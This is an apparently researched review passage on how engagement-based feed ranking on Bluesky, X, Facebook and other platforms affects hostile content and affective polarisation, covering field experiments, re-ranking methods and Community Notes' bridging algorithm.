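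Participants also answered a weekly survey about what they thought other people felt. Those with the engagement-based feed thought there was more animosity between the parties, particularly after the election. They were also worse at judging how acceptable other Bluesky users found toxic political posts, but the two university accounts differ on the direction of the error. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", while Kellogg Insight reports that users thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was. The second version is more likely to be correct, because both accounts call the result surprising and Brady explains it by saying that toxic posts often start fights, and someone who sees the fights may conclude that people disapprove.

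It is less clear whether the feeds changed participants' own animosity. The team planned to make this a main outcome, but a referee warned that the sample was too small, so they replaced it with people's perceptions of animosity. They kept a feeling thermometer as an exploratory measure. According to a referee's summary of the draft, participants with the chronological feed ended up feeling less animosity and perceiving less in others. Neither university account mentions the result for participants' own animosity, so it deserves less weight than the findings about what people saw.

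After the election, participants with the diversified extremity feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed did. This does not show that they would have used it more, because the study required everyone to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week.

### Why hostile posts rise

Participants in the Bluesky study who had the engagement-based feed saw more outrage but did not like, share or write significantly more of it, and Kellogg Insight reports that hardly anyone in the study engaged with such posts at all. This does not fit well with the explanation that each user clicks on hostile posts and the ranking learns to provide more. A small group of very active people wrote most of the posts expressing outrage and also supplied most of the engagement. Because the engagement-based feed started with the posts most popular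 across the network, this group's tastes affected what everyone else saw.

Replies may be part of the explanation on X. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, looked only at posts from accounts that their 715 American participants followed, and checked which ones X promoted to the "For You" feed. This removes a complication in Milli and colleagues' comparison, where the ranked feed could also include tweets from accounts that users didn't follow. A language model labelled the posts for 19 basic human values, such as caring and tradition, and the researchers compared these labels with the values participants said they held.

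People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among posts from those accounts, the values X promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. X gave more prominence to posts about tradition, security and following rules, and less to posts about caring for others. None of these values is hostility, so the study is only indirect evidence about hostile posts. Its more useful finding is that people tended to like and repost things that matched their values, but their replies matched much less well, and Democrats' replies correlated slightly negatively with their values.

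This makes sense if people often reply in order to argue. X's model gives replies heavy weight, so it could learn to show people more posts to argue with, and each new argument would then strengthen the pattern. Epstein and colleagues say this still needs a causal test. Their evidence on replies is also thin. Participants produced 961 analysable engagements, and if 6.8 per cent of these were replies, as in the data overall, the result depends on about 65 replies.

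Hostile posts could also get more engagement only because they tend to be about politics, or because hostile people spend a lot of time online. Piccardi and colleagues found that posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA) drew no more engagement than other political posts. To find out whether hostility itself holds people's attention, researchers have to remove it from feeds and measure how engagement changes.

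*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 experiment with 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on a computer. For six weeks, a browser extension hid any post or comment from about half of them if software predicted that at least three in ten people would call it toxic. It hid about 7 per cent of what this group would have seen. The platforms could not detect the hiding, so their rankings did not adapt to it.

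People in this group spent 1.3 minutes (9 per cent) less per day on Facebook and saw 27 per cent fewer adverts there. An index of all engagement measures across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. They also spent 1.8 minutes more per day on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, so hostility seems to have affected where they spent their time more than whether they went online.

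The experiment had no group that lost an equal number of harmless posts, so some of the fall could have come from having less to read. To address this, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people, in which some saw more toxic posts than others. Those who saw more were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments. There were also signs that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts, though not to read posts that merely contained swearing. Curiosity about an argument would explain why people opened the comments even if they did not enjoy the hateful posts.

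Hostile posts may also have some value to the people who read them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, ran a similar experiment with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD and increased loneliness, while hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect on symptoms. Most of the hidden political posts with a clear affiliation came from the user's own side. Someone who no longer sees friends ranting about the other party sees less hostility, but also less of what those friends care about.

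*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, with 100,000 users each. The first reduced views of offensive comments by 12 per cent, and the second reduced views of offensive posts by 95 per cent. Neither trial changed how often people visited or how much they read. The samples were large enough to detect effects of about 0.02 SD, less than half the fall in the 2022 experiment's engagement index.

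The most likely reason for the difference is that Nextdoor had little hostility to remove. In the first trial, users without the filter saw about 360 comments in a month, and only two or three of them had been reported as offensive. The second trial used a toxicity threshold of 0.7, whereas the 2022 experiment hid anything above 0.3. People on Nextdoor also use their real names and talk to others who live nearby. Promoting hostile posts would raise engagement less on a site like this than on Twitter.

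### Whether users become more hostile themselves

If seeing hostile posts leads people to write more of them, a small bias towards such posts in the ranking could grow over time. The 2022 experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues supports this idea. When they hid other people's toxic posts, the average toxicity of what participants wrote fell by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter. This does not show that participants became kinder, because they also had fewer insults to reply to.

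In other field studies, however, people on Bluesky did not change how they posted, and Nextdoor users wrote as many offensive posts and comments as before. An effect would have been hard to detect on Nextdoor, because the first trial had only about one reported comment for every 80 users in a month. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated social network. In these, engagement ranking led participants to overestimate how common moral, emotional and partisan posts were, which made them intend to post more of the same. It may be easier to change what people say they will post in a short simulation than what they post on a real account.

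The answer also depends on whether researchers count hostile posts or measure their share of all posts. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok, found that users shared fewer toxic posts when researchers removed personalised ranking. Most of this fall came from users viewing fewer posts overall, and a smaller part from a lower tendency to share toxic ones. A platform could therefore report a fall in toxic sharing even if toxic posts made up almost the same share of what users still shared.

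### Where chronological feeds do worse

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Meta's 2020 election experiment, in which people with a chronological feed saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both Facebook and Instagram. This experiment and the Bluesky one tested different ranking systems, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. All three Bluesky feeds had basic filters for spam, bots and hate speech, but Brady and colleagues' engagement-based feed then ranked posts almost purely by expected engagement. Meta's ranking also took quality into account, for example by penalising sources with a poor record, so switching to a chronological feed removed those penalties along with the predictions of likes and comments.

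That would explain why one kind of bad content fell while another rose. A penalty on dubious websites doesn't affect a cousin's insult, which may rank highly because it attracts comments. A chronological feed removes both the penalty and the insult's advantage. Whether that feed is better depends on which kind of content a person minds more and how much of each the accounts they follow produce.

Chronological feeds also reward people for posting often. If someone follows 50 accounts that post once a day and one that posts 25 times, that one account fills a third of the feed, even if the person has little interest in its posts. Brady and colleagues penalised very frequent posters because such users tend to be more politically extreme. A purely chronological feed has neither this penalty nor X's penalty for repeated posts by one author.

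A chronological feed doesn't show what people would see if engagement ranking had never existed. Milli and colleagues note that people often follow accounts they discovered through the ranked feed, and those accounts' posts then appear in the chronological feed too. People may also have learned to write angrier posts because such posts rank higher. Both feeds would then have become more hostile, so comparing them would underestimate how much hostility the ranking had added.

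## Do current feeds make partisans dislike each other more?

No experiment that switched an existing feed or feature on or off has yet shown a clear change in how much partisans dislike each other. Researchers have run such experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X for up to three months, with tens of thousands of participants. The results make it unlikely that changing one person's feed has a large effect on that person's feelings within three months. They are much weaker evidence of how a decade of ranked feeds has affected a whole country.

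### Changing Facebook's feed in 2020

Meta and outside academics jointly ran the largest experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta altered the feeds of randomly chosen volunteers from 24 September to 23 December, and participants answered surveys before and after the vote.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some participants a chronological feed instead of the ranked one, in samples of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). On Facebook, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds and the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. People with the chronological feed also spent much less time on both platforms, yet they ended up about as hostile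 to the other party as people with the ranked feed.

In another experiment, Meta hid every post that had been reshared from another account. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that participants saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories. They also knew less about recent events, so some of the hidden posts had been informative. Affective polarisation again did not change detectably.

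*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the popular theory that people become hostile in "echo chambers", where they hear mostly from their own side. For about half of 23,377 participants, Meta demoted posts from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share the user's politics. The share of posts from such sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent. The share from the other side rose from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent, and the share from sources with no clear leaning from 25.6 to 35.9 per cent. None of the eight main attitude measures, which included affective polarisation, changed measurably. The researchers also found no significant effect in any of 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as people with more extreme views.

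This is good evidence against a simple echo-chamber theory but weak evidence about hostile posts. The average participant saw 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143, but only about one fewer uncivil post. Most like-minded posts have nothing to do with politics, since any post from a source that shares the user's politics counts, including a cousin's pictures of her dog. Political posts made up only 6.9 per cent of what the median Facebook user saw. The chronological feed reduced incivility much more, but it also contained more political and untrustworthy content, which could have pushed feelings the other way.

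*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, July 2026) reports another experiment from the same project, in which Meta cut participants' exposure to sources that repeatedly posted falsehoods by about 70 per cent, again without measurable effects on attitudes. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, points out in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that this meant removing about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. A source also counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had caught it posting falsehoods twice. Such a small change in the feed can easily have no measurable effect even if the removed posts are harmful.

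### How small is "no effect"?

The titles and abstracts of these papers report that polarisation did not change significantly, but an imprecise study can produce a non-significant result even when the effect is fairly large. Cunningham (2023), an economist who led the survey of industry practice on ranking signals, criticises the papers for leaving out the effect sizes. According to his summary, the estimates for affective polarisation in the first three experiments were all smaller than 0.03 SD, with a margin of error of about ±0.03 SD.

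The true effects could therefore be somewhat larger than 0.03 SD. If an estimate were close to that limit, its confidence interval would reach nearly 0.06 SD, or about two degrees on a thermometer gap with an SD of 35. Nyhan and colleagues confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more, about four degrees on the same scale. So the Meta experiments are compatible with the changes of one or two degrees that researchers have achieved by re-ranking hostile posts directly, but they make it hard to believe that any of these features was adding ten degrees to the gap every few months.

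### Meta's emergency measures

Meta changed its ranking while the experiments were running. Around the election it introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that Guess and colleagues had not reported these measures, even though the measures altered the ranked feed used as the control.

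Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using separate Meta data on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of those views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24 per cent after 3 November. They argue that the emergency measures may explain a considerable part of the gap between the feeds, and that readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation.

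As a rough calculation, suppose the measures cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24 per cent for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, and did not affect the chronological feed. Without them, the ranked feed would still have had about 32 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, a smaller difference than the experiment found. The calculation is uncertain because Meta has not disclosed when most of the measures began or what each one did. A surge of false claims after the election could also have hidden part of the measures' effect.

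Participants answered the polarisation surveys in November and December, after the emergency measures had begun. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually clean version of Facebook, and might have missed harm that the ordinary version does. In the other experiments, the measures could affect both groups, so the comparison was still fair, but the difference between their feeds may have been smaller. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge the original paper's warning that a different ranking system might have produced different results. However, readers could not have learned from that warning that the system had changed midway.

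The dispute also raises the question of how independent such research can be. Meta could not block publication, and the academics took no money from the company. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company that knows it is being studied could temporarily improve its algorithm, but they present no evidence that Meta did so for that reason.

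### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that avoided this problem by running without the platform's help. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, so the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other and paid them to use it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 active US users completed the final survey.

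About three-quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand, and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could test the effect of switching in either direction. Among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, they compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who didn't. They made the reverse comparison among the 3,759 who started with the algorithmic feed. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

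| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first five effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. For example, people who switched it on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

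Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation. But the last row combines affective polarisation with party identification, and people rarely change party in seven weeks. The combined measure may therefore look more stable than the thermometer gap alone, so its near-zero values are not necessarily equally precise estimates of dislike of the other side.

### Why switching off did not undo switching on

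Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts in each feed for some participants. Political activists wrote about 27 per cent of posts in the algorithmic feed and 21 per cent in the chronological one, while news organisations wrote 11 and 27 per cent respectively. The algorithm boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

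People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. The share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so it still influenced what appeared in their chronological feeds.

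This would also help explain why the chronological feed changed so little in the Meta experiment. But the two groups on X differed in more than their starting feed. The algorithmic feed was the default, so users had to switch to the chronological one, and people who make that effort may react differently to what they see. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they could not adjust for personality.

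The explanation works better for policy views than for affective polarisation. If the algorithm had already made long-standing users hostile, and the accounts they followed kept them that way, switching it off might do nothing, but switching it on should make other people more hostile, and it did not detectably do so. This may be because many people in the chronological group had used the default feed earlier and so were not really new to it, or because dislike of a party changes more slowly than opinions about current events. The colder feelings that Milli and colleagues measured straight after each tweet may also fade.

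The rightward shift may not occur elsewhere either. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), suggests the shift was a by-product of promoting engaging posts, which happened to be more conservative at the time. Gauthier and colleagues also note that earlier studies of YouTube's recommendations found little evidence of filter bubbles.

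### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Some researchers have paid people to leave a platform, which removes the ranking along with everything else. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27 per cent $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to deactivate for one week, so the comparison covers five weeks.

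Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarisation by 0.031 SD, and leaving Instagram reduced it by 0.030 SD. Neither result was significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested, and they describe both effects as close to zero. But if the two results are independent estimates of the same effect, their average is a reduction of about 0.03 SD, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.05. This calculation was not planned in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the original test.

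Whether 0.03 SD is small depends on the comparison. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 SD a year since 1978. At that rate, five weeks away from Facebook would offset about eighteen months of growth, if the effect is real and lasts. For an individual, it would narrow the thermometer gap by about one degree.

People who left also took less part in politics online, and those who left Facebook knew less about recent news, although they may have believed fewer false stories. They spent some of the time saved on other social media, so the experiment measured the effect of leaving one platform rather than all of them.

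Many people cite an earlier experiment as evidence that Facebook polarises its users. Before the 2018 midterm elections, researchers paid people to stop using Facebook for a month, and an overall index of political polarisation fell by 0.16 SD. Cunningham points out that one component of the index was how often people reported seeing news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Leaving Facebook would naturally change their answers, and without that component the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. The experiment found no significant change in affective polarisation itself.

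### Other countries and older people

Short experiments cannot explain a rise that took decades, so researchers also look at where and when polarisation grew. The economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro produced much of this evidence, which Cunningham summarises. Between 1978 and 2020, the gap between Americans' feelings towards the two parties grew from about 25 degrees to about 50, almost entirely because feelings towards the other party became colder. Across a dozen countries, however, polarisation rose in some and fell in others, although social media spread in all of them.

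This seems to conflict with Stray and colleagues' statement that polarisation has been rising over the long term in other countries. Both claims can be true if they refer to different countries or periods. In either case, social media alone does not reliably produce a rise like the American one.

Differences by age support the same conclusion. Between 1996 and 2012, polarisation in the United States grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. Older people could hardly have become more hostile because of feeds they did not read. Cable television and talk radio are plausible alternative causes, and Cunningham cites research suggesting that cable news could account for a rise as large as the one between 2000 and 2008.

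These comparisons are stronger evidence against social media being the main cause than against it being a contributor. The age data end four years before Twitter and Instagram started ranking by predicted engagement. Feeds might also increase partisan dislike more in a country with two hostile parties than in one where parties regularly govern together, and an average across countries would hide that effect. Social media can also reach people who never go online, through television coverage of politicians' tweets.

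### Years of use and whole networks

Cunningham doubts that social media is the main cause of American polarisation, but he thinks the Meta experiments provide little evidence for that conclusion. The experiments changed part of one platform for a few weeks, for individuals whose friends and families kept their old feeds. He guesses that the total effect of social media could be ten or twenty times as large as the effects such experiments measure.

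If an experiment cannot rule out an effect of 0.03 SD, applying that multiplier gives a possible effect of 0.3 to 0.6 SD. At the average rate of growth since 1978, American polarisation would have risen by about 0.3 SD between Facebook's launch in 2004 and 2020. The experiments are therefore compatible with social media having caused all of that rise or none of it. The multiplier is only a rough guess, but a much smaller one would still allow for a meaningful contribution.

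Nyhan and colleagues suggest longer experiments, which would help detect effects that build up over years, and studies of new users, whose views and followed accounts the platform has not yet influenced. Their own experiment reduced like-minded content because increasing it might have harmed participants. Adding such content could have a larger effect than removing it, so their result does not show that echo chambers are harmless to someone entering one.

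Even in a longer experiment, participants would still be exposed to the effects of other people's ranked feeds. People with a chronological feed still read posts by friends who found their material in a ranked feed, and politicians and journalists write for their whole audience. In Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, Meta altered the feeds of about 12,000 people, or roughly one in 20,000 American Facebook users. That was too few for any member of Congress to notice, let alone to attack the other party less in response.

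Suppose engagement ranking widens a person's thermometer gap in two ways. What appears in their own feed adds *a* degrees, and the angrier posts, speeches and news coverage that ranking encourages add *b* degrees for everyone. An experiment that switches off ranking for a few thousand people can only measure *a*, because *b* still affects both of the groups it compares. Switching off ranking for everyone would eventually remove *a* + *b*. If *a* were 0.5 and *b* were 3, even a perfect experiment would measure only 0.5 degrees of a 3.5-degree effect.

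A holdout has the same limitation, because cancelling out the effect of the news also cancels out any effect the platform has on the news. There is some reason to think *b* is above zero, since Rathje and colleagues found that members of Congress get far more shares when they post about the other side. Nobody has measured how much of politicians' hostility comes from the reward of extra shares, and some politicians attacked their opponents just as fiercely on talk radio.

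To measure *b*, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities whose members mostly read each other, and keep them changed long enough for politicians and creators to adapt. A platform could introduce a new ranking in some countries a year before others and survey people in all of them. But comparing twenty countries gives far less statistical power than comparing twenty thousand people, and elections or scandals in a few countries could easily hide a change of several degrees.

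## How could a feed be re-ranked to reduce affective polarisation?

Switching off a feed's ranking changes many things at once, including some that probably help. Re-ranking is more selective. The platform's system picks the posts as usual, and an extra step then moves some up or down based on how they seem likely to affect readers' feelings about the other party. Some versions also delete posts or add new ones. The methods differ mainly in what counts as a good post. The most obvious option is to promote posts from the other side, which has had mixed results.

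### Showing people the other side

People may dislike their opponents partly because they rarely hear from them. A recommender could estimate which side each user and source is on, and raise the scores of posts from the side opposite the user's.

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) cite a large literature in which face-to-face contact between rival groups weakens stereotypes. They tested whether contact through a feed does the same. In late 2017 they offered Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter regularly $11 to follow an automated account for a month. It retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and non-profit groups on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the tweets.

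Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale. For the 53 who answered every question about the tweets correctly, the estimate was 0.60 points. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but that change was not statistically significant. The scale consisted of ten statements about policy, so the experiment does not show whether Republicans also came to like Democrats less. Bail and colleagues could not identify the cause of the Republicans' shift. They suggest that the choice of sources may have increased it, since prominent political figures are more polarised than ordinary voters.

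A larger experiment on Facebook had a more encouraging result. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, recruited 37,494 Americans and offered randomly chosen participants subscriptions to up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, or four conservative ones, such as Fox News. Participants subscribed by clicking a "Like Page" button and were not paid to do so. About half subscribed to at least one outlet. Two months later, the thermometer gap was 0.58 degrees smaller among people who had been offered the other side's outlets than among people offered their own side's. Levy estimated the effect at 0.96 degrees for those who subscribed. The thermometer result is weak by itself because it was significant only at the 10 per cent level, but an index of five measures of affective polarisation also fell by 0.03 SD. Political opinions did not change.

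*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* treats the two findings as conflicting, but both could be true even of the same person. A Republican might become firmer in their views on taxes and still come to understand why Democrats disagree. In Levy's experiment, the measure that changed most was how difficult people found it to see things from each party's point of view.

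Levy also points out that Bail and colleagues paid people to keep reading and asked them to turn off Twitter's own ranking so that they would see the tweets. In the Facebook experiment, a conservative who can't stand MSNBC could decline to subscribe. A recommender that shows everyone opposing posts falls between these two designs, because users would not have chosen the posts but could scroll past them.

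Facebook's ranking also showed people fewer posts from outlets they had subscribed to when those outlets were from the other side rather than their own. Levy found that the ranking contributed more to this shortfall than people's reluctance to subscribe did. Participants appeared to use Facebook less after being offered opposing outlets, which would give a platform a commercial reason to show fewer of those outlets' posts.

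Levy roughly estimated that an even split between the two sides' news in the feed would narrow the thermometer gap by 3.94 degrees, based on the small group who had also installed tracking software. If the feed matched the mix of news that people read outside Facebook, the gap would narrow by between 0.24 and 0.62 degrees. The Meta experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, which reduced like-minded sources by a third, found no measurable change.

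The effect of a more politically diverse feed probably depends largely on which opponents people see. If a platform raises the scores of all opposing posts equally and otherwise keeps ranking by engagement, the opposing posts that provoke the most replies will reach the top. Stray therefore suggests combining diversity with measures of civility, though he noted in 2021 that nobody had tested diversity-based methods at scale.

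### Demoting hostile posts and promoting constructive ones

A feed can also rank posts by tone, regardless of which side they come from. The re-ranker scores each post in a batch for hostility or constructive qualities, then sorts the batch. It could use any of the scores described earlier, including AAPA scores and Perspective's attributes.

Stray and colleagues built two re-ranking algorithms for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. "Uprank Bridging" sorted posts and comments by the average of constructive attributes such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" took the same average and subtracted half of a toxicity score and half of a score they called persuasion. The negative attributes included insults, attacks on someone's identity, moral outrage, scapegoating and alienation.

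Both versions replaced the platform's order within each batch, but the engagement predictions still determined which posts entered it. On average, a post moved by about 30 per cent of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50 posts on X. Neither version deleted anything, so a person who read all 50 posts would see exactly what the platform had chosen. This kind of re-ranking works only because most people stop scrolling before the end.

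Demoting hostile posts makes sense if a few of them cause most of the polarisation. It can do little for someone whose feed contains hardly any. A classifier that detects moral outrage will also flag posts by people who are angry about a real injustice, and demoting those posts may make the feed calmer while hiding something readers ought to know about.

Promotion has a different weakness, because the constructive attributes need not have anything to do with politics. A kind comment about a neighbour's sick dog can easily score higher than a dry but fair exchange about tax. The feed may then become more pleasant without showing users any reasonable political opponents. Re-ordering comments could help more than re-ordering posts, since people often see how the other side behaves in the first replies under a political post. But neither method can promote civil opponents whose posts or comments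 aren't in the batch being re-ranked.

### Adding posts from elsewhere

Two other feeds in the challenge avoided that problem by adding posts of their own. "Add News" drew on 95 outlets that the rating services NewsGuard and Ad Fontes both considered reliable. The designers gave left-leaning outlets as a group a quarter of the weight, right-leaning outlets a quarter, and moderate outlets half. Software then queued the recent news posts most similar to what each participant's feed had been showing. These additions could make up no more than 15 per cent of a person's daily posts.

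The designers hoped factual news would leave people better informed, and Levy's results gave some reason to expect warmer feelings toward the other party as well. But matching by topic can undo the political balance, because the designers did not try to preserve the mix of outlets at that stage. Someone whose feed is full of stories about border crime might mostly get more of them from right-leaning outlets. Reliable news can also make people angry with the other party, especially during an election.

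"Challenging Stereotypes" replaced posts instead of just adding them. It addressed a different cause of hostility, which is that people think their opponents are more extreme and more alike than they are. A post that breaks the stereotype might correct this, particularly if it comes from a source the reader already trusts. The procedure was as follows:

1. The system regularly collected posts from a list of several hundred accounts, pages and forums.
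2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated each post for how ideologically surprising it was. The designers' examples included a conservative supporting abortion rights and Texas producing more solar energy than California.
3. Filters removed outrage-bait, conspiracy theories, very pessimistic posts and strongly partisan ones.
4. When a participant opened the feed, a faster classifier found the most political fifth of the posts and replaced them with posts from the queue, alternating between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning ones.

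The system also looked for posts that a participant would disagree with from a source they usually agreed with, or the reverse. To do this, it used the participant's survey answers on nine issues, which a platform would normally have to guess.

A surprising post may fail to change the stereotype because readers can treat it as an exception. A Democrat who sees a conservative defending abortion rights might decide that this person is unusually sensible and think no better of other conservatives. Other conservatives may see the person as a traitor. Replacing political posts, unlike re-ordering them, may also remove posts from friends or from groups the user cares about.

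### Bridging-based ranking and Community Notes

All these methods rely on somebody's theory of which content is good for people. Bridging-based ranking instead uses the reactions of people who usually disagree, and rewards posts that both sides value. Aviv Ovadya made an early case for it in the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022). In his example of two articles about immigration, engagement ranking would tend to promote the one likely to deepen the divide, while bridging-based ranking would tend to promote the one likely to help the two sides understand each other. Ovadya also argued that a platform could find bridging posts from patterns of interaction alone, without analysing their content, which would help with video and with languages that software handles badly.

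The best-known working example is Community Notes, which Twitter (now X) launched as Birdwatch in 2021. Volunteers write short notes that add context to potentially misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it as helpful. It publishes the algorithm and the data.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how the original system worked. A "helpful" rating counted as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, and the model predicted each rating from four parts:

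predicted rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general mean reflects how often people rate notes as helpful. The rater term is higher for generous raters. Each rater and each note also has a viewpoint, a single number that can be positive or negative. The product of the two viewpoints raises the predicted rating if their signs match and lowers it if they differ. The note term is the part of a note's ratings that the rest of the model doesn't explain, and it alone decides whether the public sees the note. A note counted as helpful if this term reached 0.40 and as unhelpful if it was −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

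The system infers viewpoints from how users rated notes, without being told who is a Democrat or a Republican. It searches for the viewpoint and helpfulness scores that best reproduce those ratings, with a penalty for every score that differs from zero. Wojcik and colleagues made this penalty five times as heavy for a note's helpfulness score (0.15) as for the viewpoint scores (0.03), so the model explains the ratings by viewpoint as much as it can before attributing any of them to a note's helpfulness.

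The table illustrates the effect with four invented notes, each with ten ratings. It gives the best-fitting note terms when the general mean is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. The penalties apply once per rating.

| "Helpful" ratings from the left | "Helpful" ratings from the right | Share "helpful" | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|
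| 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.01 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.26 |
| 10 of 10 | no ratings | 100% | 0.08 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.43 |

Only the last note reaches 0.40. The first two have the same share of "helpful" ratings, but the first gets almost no credit because viewpoint explains its ratings nearly perfectly. All ten of the third note's ratings are 0.5 above the mean, which the model could attribute to the note's quality or to its politics. Since the penalty on viewpoint is a fifth as heavy as the penalty on quality, the best fit attributes five times as much to politics (0.41) as to quality (0.08). Twitter's earlier rule only required 84 per cent of ratings to be "helpful", so ten left-wing raters could have got this note published without anyone on the right agreeing.

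Wojcik and colleagues compared the new formula with the old rule in a survey of Twitter users. Democrats found the notes chosen by the new formula about three percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans about ten points. Compared with people who saw only the misleading tweet, those who also saw notes chosen by the new formula were 41 per cent less likely to agree with the tweet, and those who saw notes chosen by the old rule were 22 per cent less likely. A later survey with other notes gave 26 per cent for the new formula. This figure may be more reliable, because the researchers had used the first survey to choose among several algorithms.

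In the later survey, nearly 80 per cent of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. The surveys also measured belief in misleading claims, and a correction that both sides accept may not make them like each other more.

The system had other weaknesses that would carry over to a feed. It ran the calculation twice, and before the second run it dropped raters who had agreed with the provisional result less than two-thirds of the time. Together with a rule about the quality of people's own notes, this removed roughly half of all raters. The filter was meant to keep out careless or malicious raters, but it also gave contributors a reason to predict the verdict instead of saying what they thought.

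Representing viewpoint with a single number is another limitation. Adding a second number barely improved the predictions in the early American data, but in a country divided by both religion and region, one number could capture only one of those divisions. Even in the United States, a post that unites left and right against a small minority could score very well.

### From notes to posts

Ranking posts this way is harder, partly because people don't rate most posts. They like some of them, but a missing like could mean that someone disliked the post, had no opinion or never saw it. Nobody on the right rated the third note in the table, so it scores 0.08 whether they would have loved it or hated it. The same could happen with a post, so a platform would have to show posts to people on both sides to find out what each side thinks of them.

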